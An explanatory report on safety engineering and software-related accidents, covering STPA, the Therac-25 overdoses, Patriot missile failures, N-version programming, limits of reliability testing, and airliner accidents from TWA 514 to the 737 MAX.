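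The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open because the man who should have closed them was asleep. The captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed requests for one. Reason's model is useful here because it leads investigators to examine the missing light and the managers' decisions as well as the sleeping man's mistake.

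The Swiss cheese model is less helpful when the holes are connected. Dulac and colleagues discuss the engineer Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the same accident. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, managed the cargo and set the timetable each made decisions without knowing how those decisions affected the others. Each decision could be reasonable by itself, so inspecting the slices one at a time might reveal nothing wrong.

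### Leveson's method

Leveson wants engineers to treat safety as a problem of control. Every system must stay within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. A computer, pilot, manager or regulator has to enforce each limit, and needs accurate feedback to do so. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no part fails. Leveson counts interlocks, backups, insurance, law and company culture as controls. Some safety researchers find this very similar to Reason's approach, though Leveson considers it a break with the older models.

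Her method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, shows how they work.

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the limits the system must respect. On the lander, one hazard is falling too fast near the ground, so the engines must keep firing until it lands.
2. They draw the control structure. The software sends commands to the engines, and the radar and the sensors in the legs send information back.
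3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe, as in the table below.
4. They work out why each unsafe command might happen, including cases in which every part works as specified.

| Ways a command can be unsafe | "Shut down the engines" |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The engines keep running after landing and may tip the lander over |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The engines stop during the descent |
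| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engines stop just above the ground, or too long after touchdown |
| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Not applicable, because the command is a single instruction |

In the fourth step, an analyst would ask what could make the software stop the engines during the descent. One cause would be the false touchdown signal from the unfolding legs. The software could discard any such signal until the radar showed the ground was close. NASA's reviewers thought this signal was the most likely cause of the loss, though they had no data from the final descent to prove it.

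The *STPA Handbook* reports that in comparisons STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Leveson says carmakers widely use her techniques on automated systems and that use of them on commercial aircraft is growing. This is encouraging, but much of the evidence comes from people who developed or promote the method, and finding more possible causes does not prove that using STPA leads to fewer accidents. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a manager with 3,000 open problems would need another way to decide which to fix first.

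Leveson and her colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but reject his conclusion. They say he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts, and these changes often make the system less complex. Engineers also don't have to foresee every cause. For example, ships carry lifeboats although nobody can list every way a ship might sink.

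Perrow also wanted simpler and looser designs, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly over what people will give up to get such designs. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. But Leveson concedes that making a system simple enough to avoid these accidents altogether may mean cutting its goals more than its leaders will accept, so she also recommends better analysis.

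That analysis still depends on what engineers know about the machine. The Mars Polar Lander's false signals were normal and expected, so a careful analyst could have found the problem before launch. The shuttle's foam was harder to analyze. Dulac and colleagues wrote that after two decades of trying to stop the foam from coming off, NASA still did not fully understand why it did.

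## Deaths caused by software, 1985 to 2003

Software fails because someone made a mistake in writing it or in deciding what it should do, not because it physically breaks down, and every copy contains the same mistake. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six cancer patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

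### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, which converted it into X-rays, and a metal filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The main hazard was that the machine could fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, leaving nothing to weaken the beam before it reached the patient.

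The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with separate circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software for the same checks. One programmer had developed the software over several years, partly from routines written for older models.

AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983, using a fault tree. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained from the analysis. They put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, but did not justify either number.

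A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation).

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably much lower | Survived with scars and minor disability |
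| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April |

AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the design and told hospitals that the hazard rate was now at least 100,000 times lower. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to check the turntable, and the Canadian regulator asked for one that November. AECL did not install one at the time.

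The claim of a 100,000-fold improvement misled the staff at Yakima. When a patient there developed striped burns in December 1985, they looked for causes other than the machine and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that after such an improvement they had not believed the machine could be at fault. AECL also told them there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about the one at Hamilton.

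Operators had meanwhile learned to ignore the machine's warnings. One clinic had about 40 malfunctions of a single type on some days. Many error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. The operator could continue after most of them by pressing "P", for "proceed".

### Two programming errors

The Tyler operator had treated many patients and typed quickly. On 21 March 1986 she made a small typing mistake and corrected it, which led to the overdose as follows:

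1. She typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program treated the prescription as complete.
2. It began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" and returned to the bottom, all within the eight seconds. The program checked for changes only early in that period, so it missed this one.
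4. Another part of the program did pick up the "e" and moved the turntable to the electron position. No check compared the turntable with the beam settings.
5. The screen showed the correct prescription and the words "beam ready".

When the operator turned on the beam, it had the strength for X-rays but no target or filter in front of it. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescribed one. She pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up when the second beam hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

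AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and found nothing wrong. The hospital started using it again on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction and another man received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could reproduce the fault, which required typing fast. AECL's engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager told him this.

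AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. This blocked the only cause of an overdose that anyone understood, but the second Yakima overdose came from a different error.

During set-up, the program repeatedly ran a routine that added one to a counter. If the counter was not zero, the program had to check the turntable before allowing the beam. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program briefly skipped the check. The Yakima operator had put the turntable in a position meant only for aiming, with a mirror and a lamp. He apparently pressed the "set" button while the counter was at zero, and the beam came on at full strength. That position had no instrument to measure the dose, so the console showed none, and he too pressed "P".

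Programmers easily corrected the error by setting the counter to a fixed number instead of adding one, but nobody could know how many similar errors remained. A new circuit offered better protection because it would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. It had been planned after the Tyler deaths but not yet installed. An AECL manager said that the planned changes would have prevented the second Yakima overdose too.

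The older Therac-20 provides good evidence that such hardware works. One at the University of Chicago blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger experimented with the students' odd ways of editing and found the same software error. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off every time. The blown fuses were near misses, but they looked like an electrical nuisance until two people had died in Texas.

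*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), a review written thirty years after the accidents, concludes that software by itself is neither safe nor dangerous. Its safety depends on the machine it controls and how people use that machine, so a long safety record in one setting is weak evidence that the software will be safe in another.

### Patriot missiles in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot air-defence system also had problems when its use changed. Its designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War of 1991 the US Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew more than twice as fast, and left some batteries running for days.

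On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base had been on for more than 100 hours and did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

The clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends (0.000110011…), just as one third never ends in decimal, so the computer had to cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, showed that cutting it after 23 binary digits makes it too small by 0.1 × 2^-20, or about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. One hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, so the total error is:

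3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2^-20 = 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.343 seconds

After detecting a possible Scud, the system predicted where it would be next and searched only there. According to GAO, the error shifted this search area by 687 metres after 100 hours. After about 20 hours, the shift would have been large enough for the system to lose a Scud.

Skeel points out that a slow clock should not have mattered much, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and an equal error in both times cancels. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion during the war and had not inserted it everywhere. The program therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole error of a third of a second and seems to have made tracking worse than if they had not changed the conversion at all.

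Israel had warned the Army two weeks earlier that its Patriots lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. Army officials assumed nobody else ran the system that long. They prepared a correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

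The clock error kept the battery from firing, but the soldiers might have died even if it had fired. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

Patriot missile batteries made 11 launches in the 2003 Iraq war, two of which shot down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. One killed the two crew of a British Tornado, and the other killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F-18. When the Tornado approached, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode and would fire unless a person stopped them. Much of their software came from an older system for stopping nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where nearly every object would be hostile. This biased the software towards shooting, and neither commanders nor crews realised it.

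After the Tornado, the Army put the launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before any launch, but it left the firing computer in automatic mode. When a sensor wrongly reported a Scud, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He only wanted the crews to prepare, but the computer sent the launchers a fire command as soon as they reconnected.

A person was nominally in charge both times. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He wanted better training, which would probably have helped in 2003, but training has limits. The Tyler operator was experienced, yet nearly all her information about the treatment came from the malfunctioning machine. By contrast, the American officers who dismissed a false warning of a missile attack in 1979 could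 check separate radars and satellites.

### Spare copies and separate versions

In the earlier example of emergency pumps, 5% of failures had a shared cause. For design errors in copied software the figure is 100%, because every copy has the same error, so a spare copy helps only if the computer running the first one breaks. But programmers can correct the error once and send the correction to every machine.

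Some engineers hoped to get round the problem with N-version programming, which means having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by majority vote. This greatly reduces the risk if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and the researchers accepted a version only after it passed 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program.

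Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected.

These counts also show what voting would have achieved. Suppose a system uses three of the 27 versions, picked at random, and fails whenever at least two are wrong.

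| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | 702 |
| Three versions voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Three versions voting, with the failures that occurred | about 37 |

Voting made the system about 19 times more reliable, but an engineer who assumed that failures were independent would have promised a system more than 30 times more reliable than the real one.

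The programmers made the same mistakes because they found the same things difficult. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, including several made by the most experienced real-time programmer.

The programs in the experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not apply to other problems. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments by other researchers also found more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

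Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but large language models can now do it cheaply, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new experiments with the method. If one model writes every version, the versions may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Separate teams also can't protect against a mistake in the specification, since they all follow it. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents come from such mistakes and that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors.

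### How much can testing prove?

Suppose a program fails at random at an average rate of r times per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(-rn). A tester who has seen n hours without a failure can reject any rate that would have given such a run less than, say, a 5% chance. Setting e^(-rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The same rule gave the 3,000 years for Machine B.

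AECL's quality manager told users that the Therac-25 software had been tested through 2,700 hours of use. Even if no failure occurred in that time, the test could rule out only a failure rate above about one per 900 hours. A test without failures is also evidence only about the conditions it covered, so thousands of hours with a slow typist would never have revealed the Tyler error.

Airliner certification sets a much harder target. A failure that would be catastrophic should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

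| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991; journal version 1993) argues that these numbers cannot be avoided. Many engineers hoped to test a program, fix each error as it appeared, and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six small programs. Even on generous assumptions, finding the last error that had to be removed would alone take 19 to 66 years of testing.

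Voting between versions does not solve the problem either. Take three programs that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, at least two will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours, but if they don't, the system could fail as often as every 100 hours or so. Engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which for a very reliable system takes as long as testing the whole system. A hundred years of tests would probably miss a shared failure that happens once in ten million hours.

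*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry of the British Civil Aviation Authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified.

A mathematical proof might do better than testing because it covers every possible input, not just a sample. Trying to prove that the strong beam can never come on unless the turntable is in the X-ray position would have exposed both known Therac-25 errors. But someone would first have had to specify that requirement, and such proofs are much easier for short programs like Ontario Hydro's 6,000-line shutdown system. Butler and Finelli add that no practical experiment could show whether proofs or multiple versions produce safer software at this level.

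Engineers could also count evidence from before the test, such as the quality of the programmers' work or the record of similar products. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. She could conclude that it will probably last a billion hours only if she believed something close to that before the test. Prior evidence can also mislead, as it did when AECL reused Therac-20 routines that had never hurt anyone. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* (1996), Strigini and Fenton still thought it impossible to demonstrate very high dependability before software was in use.

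Leveson would leave such probabilities out of safety decisions. She says that in every software accident she has studied over 30 years, someone had used a risk calculation to argue that it could not happen. She studied only accidents, so this doesn't show how often the calculations are right. She prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can check, such as measurements and test results. Before the programme began in 1963, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. Over the next 54 years, it lost none of the submarines that the programme covered. At the old rate, the chance of losing none in that time was about 1 in 66 million, so luck doesn't explain the improvement. But SUBSAFE is mainly about keeping water out of the hull, and inspectors can examine a weld much more completely than a large piece of software.

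The most practical answer is to rely less on the software. *Design for Validation* recommends systems whose reliability depends directly only on what engineers can measure accurately. Suppose a program gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and a separate interlock fails to block it 1 time in 100,000. Together they cause an accident about once in a billion hours. Engineers could support the first figure by running ten machines for four months without a dangerous command, and the second by testing the interlock 300,000 times without a failure. The calculation still assumes that the failures are independent, but a mechanical lock and a program have far fewer causes of failure in common than two programs do. The approach works for a radiation machine because the interlock can turn off the beam, but not for an airliner's flight controls, which have to keep working.

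Testing many copies in parallel also saves time, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the copies meet different situations. Butler and Finelli used a stricter target, one catastrophic failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Airlines run thousands of copies, but with passengers aboard. If 10,000 airliners with the same software each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would together reach three billion hours in a century, provided nobody changed the program.

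## Airliners, 1974 to 2026

Airlines have learned from accidents better than almost any other industry. Arnold Barnett, who studies air safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts how many passengers board an aircraft for each one who dies. His figures, reported in MIT News' *Study*, include deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
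|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk of dying on a flight roughly halved every ten years. At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,500 years, on average, before dying in an accident.

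Barnett credits technology, training and the work of regulators and investigators, but his figures don't measure how much each contributed. The improvement has also been uneven. In the safest countries, about one boarding in 80 million ended in death in 2018–22. In the countries with the worst record, the risk was 36.5 times as high, or about one in 2.2 million, which is close to the world average around 2000.

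### Counting the accidents of 2025

Airline crashes are now so rare that a single year's figures depend heavily on what one counts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations aviation agency, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents airlines.

| Who counted | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5.7 tonnes | 4 | 387 |
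| IATA (2026) | Commercial flights by jets and turboprops of 5.7 tonnes or more, including charter and cargo | 8 | 394 (on board only) |
| Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) | Large jets, except those built in China and the former Soviet Union | 3 | 83 |

Boeing's total is so low mainly because it omits Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust just after take-off in June 2025. The crash killed 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing excludes accidents whose cause is still officially unknown, and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also omits the crash. Boeing's rule may help analysts who sort accidents by cause, but it makes 2025 look far safer than it was.

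ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because Air India 171 accounted for two-thirds of the 2025 total. The death rate was 78 per billion passengers, or about one in 12.8 million. That is slightly worse than Barnett's figure for 2018–22, but one bad year doesn't prove that progress has stopped. IATA's five-year average improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

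### Flying into mountains

For decades the deadliest type of airline crash was what safety specialists call controlled flight into terrain. The aircraft worked properly, but the crew did not know how close the ground was and flew into it.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was flying through cloud toward Dulles airport, near Washington. The controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles away. The captain thought this meant he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, but that altitude was safe only much closer to the airport. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 727-231 N54328, Sunday 1 December 1974* quotes him from the cockpit recording: "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." The aircraft hit a mountain 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

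Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* summarises the investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The board found that the crew should have seen from their chart that 1,800 feet was too low. But it traced their decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which left the pilots and the controller with different ideas of who was responsible for the aircraft's height. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had known about such confusion for several years. According to the findings reproduced by the FAA (2022), the flight was a "nonradar arrival" under the agency's handbook, which did not define the term.

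The engineer Don Bateman had been working on a warning device since the late 1960s, and a few airlines already used it. It measured the aircraft's height with a radio beam pointing straight down, calculated how quickly the ground was getting closer, and sounded an alarm if the aircraft was in danger of hitting it. According to the NTSB, the FAA now required the device on large airliners by 1 December 1975. That was exactly a year after the crash, whereas British railways had waited more than 15 years for a law on automatic brakes.

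AOPA's *Breaking the Chain* describes two weaknesses in the device. Its beam pointed down and could not detect a cliff ahead, so the warning might come only a few seconds before impact. It also gave many false alarms. Some crews learned to ignore it, much as the Therac-25's operators learned to press "P", and others wasted time wondering whether to believe it.

In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The aircraft had a ground proximity warning system, but the alarm sounded only about 12 seconds before impact. Bateman's team was already developing a better version, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map of the world's terrain so that it can warn of a mountain well in advance. Potter (2006), in *SE001*, reports that government studies found the new version could have prevented 95–100% of the crashes they examined.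 The FAA made it compulsory from 2000, with a final deadline in 2005.

AOPA gives the rate of such crashes for large Western-built jets before and after these changes.

| Region | 1965–74 | 1995–2002 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America and western Europe | 1 in 830,000 flights | 1 in 91 million flights | 110 times |
| Rest of the world | 1 in 1 million flights | 1 in 1.6 million flights | 1.6 times |

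Flight International's *North America and western Europe's accidents fall* gives the risk in the rest of the world as one in 16 million but also calls it stagnant, so the figure is probably a misprint for one in 1.6 million.

The figure of one crash in 91 million flights must be based on a single crash, because Airbus's traffic figures imply that all the world's jets made only about 150 million flights in those eight years, too few for two crashes at that rate. Even so, the true rate was, with 95% confidence, no worse than about one in 19 million, which would still be more than 20 times better than before.

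The map-based system can't explain most of this fall, because airlines were only starting to install it in the late 1990s. The first device, clearer approach procedures, better radar and better training must have caused much of the fall. The later evidence for the map-based system is stronger. Boeing counted 57 fatal terrain crashes of large jets worldwide from 1987 to 2005, or three a year, but only one in the ten years to 2025, although traffic had roughly doubled.

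Smaller aircraft have improved less. Flight Safety Foundation cites an IATA count, which includes smaller airliners, of 42 fatal terrain crashes from 2008 to 2017. In 2025, 48 people died when a turboprop flew into terrain.

A warning also helps only if the crew responds. In July 2010 the pilots of an Airblue Airbus A321 near Islamabad received repeated warnings for about a minute and still flew into the hills, killing 152 people. In 2003 a tired crew in Pennsylvania set their altimeter wrongly and levelled off more than 1,000 feet too low. The first officer mistook the terrain alarm for a different one. An agitated controller finally got them to climb, and they missed an aerial by an estimated 85 feet. In Guam in 2002, by contrast, the controller cancelled the alarm on his own screen without telling the pilots, and the warning in the cockpit saved the aircraft.

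### Investigators, recorders and near-miss reports

The NTSB could fault the FAA for its part in the TWA crash because the two agencies were separate. Congress made the board more independent with a 1974 law that took it out of the Department of Transportation. The board investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules or punish anyone. International rules likewise say that the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Some people now want a similar body for AI incidents.

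Investigators depend heavily on two recorders in crash-resistant cases. One stores measurements such as speed, height and control positions, and the other stores cockpit sound. Without the cockpit recording, nobody would have known why the TWA captain descended.

This system works less well than its reputation suggests. International rules require countries to complete and publish accident reports, but IATA found that they had done so for only 63% of accidents from 2019 to 2023. The figure was 78% in North America and 19% in Africa, which also had the highest accident rate of any region.

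The TWA crash also exposed a gap in the reporting of near misses. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through United's own scheme, and United warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. Similarly, when a valve stuck at the Davis-Besse reactor three years later, the warning did not reach another plant that needed it.

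Five months after the crash the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report hazards. Many of them distrusted a scheme run by the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no such power, took over the reports. ALPA's *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the American pilots' union, counts this confidential system among the main reforms that followed the crash. It works as follows:

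1. A pilot who has made a mistake sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA's analysts may phone the pilot for details. They then remove the name and anything else that could identify the person.
3. They warn the FAA or the airlines about urgent hazards and put the anonymous report in a public database.
4. If the FAA later learns of the mistake by another route, it will usually not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.

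The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. This seems a sensible bargain, since the regulator gives up punishing honest mistakes that it would probably never have heard about otherwise.

One report came from a crew approaching Hayden, Colorado, in cloud at night in 2004. They misread their chart and descended too early, as the TWA crew had, but the map-based system warned them in time. Such reports show how a mistake happens but not how often, because people choose what to report and are more likely to report when they want the protection.

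### Bainbridge's ironies

Better automation also prevented many accidents. Airbus says jets whose computers keep the aircraft within safe limits have a 91% lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight than the previous generation. Airbus makes most of these jets, which also tend to be newer and have better-equipped operators, but these factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

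Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, saw that automation would also cause problems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the rest, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automation and at taking over from it. Laboratory studies have shown that even a motivated person loses attention after about half an hour of watching a screen on which little happens. Taking over is harder still, because skills fade without practice and someone who hasn't been controlling the machine needs time to work out what it is doing. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so the person takes over when the situation is already bad.

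Suppose an autopilot fails once in 100 flights. A pilot has to take over several times a year and gets good at it. Engineers then improve the autopilot so that it fails once in 100,000 flights. Most pilots will now never see a failure, and those who do will be handling one for the first time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person's help, may need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but she noted that they can't reproduce failures nobody has foreseen.

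The argument explains why some of the remaining accidents look so avoidable. It does not show that automation makes flying more dangerous overall, and the accident rates suggest the opposite.

### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot switched itself off. The flight computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps a pilot from stalling the aircraft, because they could no longer trust the speed. (A stalled wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.)

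The aircraft was flying normally at that moment and would probably have kept doing so if the pilots had held its attitude and engine power steady. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The tubes had cleared within about a minute, but the co-pilot kept pulling back most of the way down. Neither the other co-pilot nor the returning captain understood what was happening. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing everyone on board.

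The stall warning may have misled the pilots. Its designers programmed it to go silent when the measured speed was below 60 knots, since such a reading would normally be an error. In the deep stall, the measured speed fell that low and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading rose and the warning started again.

Every part of Bainbridge's argument applies here. Without warning, at night, the autopilot handed an unfamiliar problem to pilots who had little practice in flying by hand. France's accident investigation bureau found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

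In the year or so before the crash, Air France had recorded nine incidents in which its A330s and A340s temporarily lost airspeed readings. The crews coped each time, which made the fault look less dangerous than it was. The airline had already decided to replace the tubes, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash.

Investigators learned about the blocked tubes within days from automatic messages the aircraft had sent, but they did not know why this crew had failed to cope when others had. The recorders lay almost 4,000 metres down, and searchers took nearly two years to find them. Regulators later required pilots to practise recovering from stalls, and required the locator beacons on new recorders to last 90 days instead of 30.

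### The 737 MAX

In 2010 Airbus began selling a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft from the 1960s. The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the airflow, the engines added lift, which made the nose rise too easily. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

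Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, which almost never happen on passenger flights. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, where the tail must move further to have the same effect.

| | Early design | Final design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | At high speed | At high and low speed |
| What triggered it | A steep angle and a high g-force | A steep angle alone |
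| Sensors measuring the angle | One | One |
| Largest tail movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. With the g-force condition gone, one faulty sensor could activate it. If the pilots corrected the tail with their thumb switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Two full activations without a correction could move the tail almost to its limit.

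Certification rules classify a failure by how bad its effects are. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, but the target for a catastrophic one is once in a billion. Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as major because it assumed that the pilots would notice within seconds, correct the tail with the thumb switches and, if necessary, cut the power to its motor. That assumption made a single sensor acceptable, but the same failure would destroy the aircraft if the crew did not react in time.

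Boeing had evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A congressional investigation found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so it was relying on pilots to respond quickly to a system they did not know existed.

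On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew, who cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. Their report to the mechanics left out much of what happened. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. They corrected the tail more than 20 times while other false alarms sounded, then lost control. The crash killed all 189 people on board.

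On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews how to cut the power to the tail motor. Early in December its analysts estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life. They assumed that about 4,800 aircraft would be in service for decades and that 99 crews in 100 would cope. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software.

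The decision looks less strange given how low the estimated risk was over a few months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 accidents would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The roughly 300 MAXs that airlines then had would accumulate about 110 aircraft-years in the four and a half months after the first crash, so the chance of another crash in that time was only about 1%.

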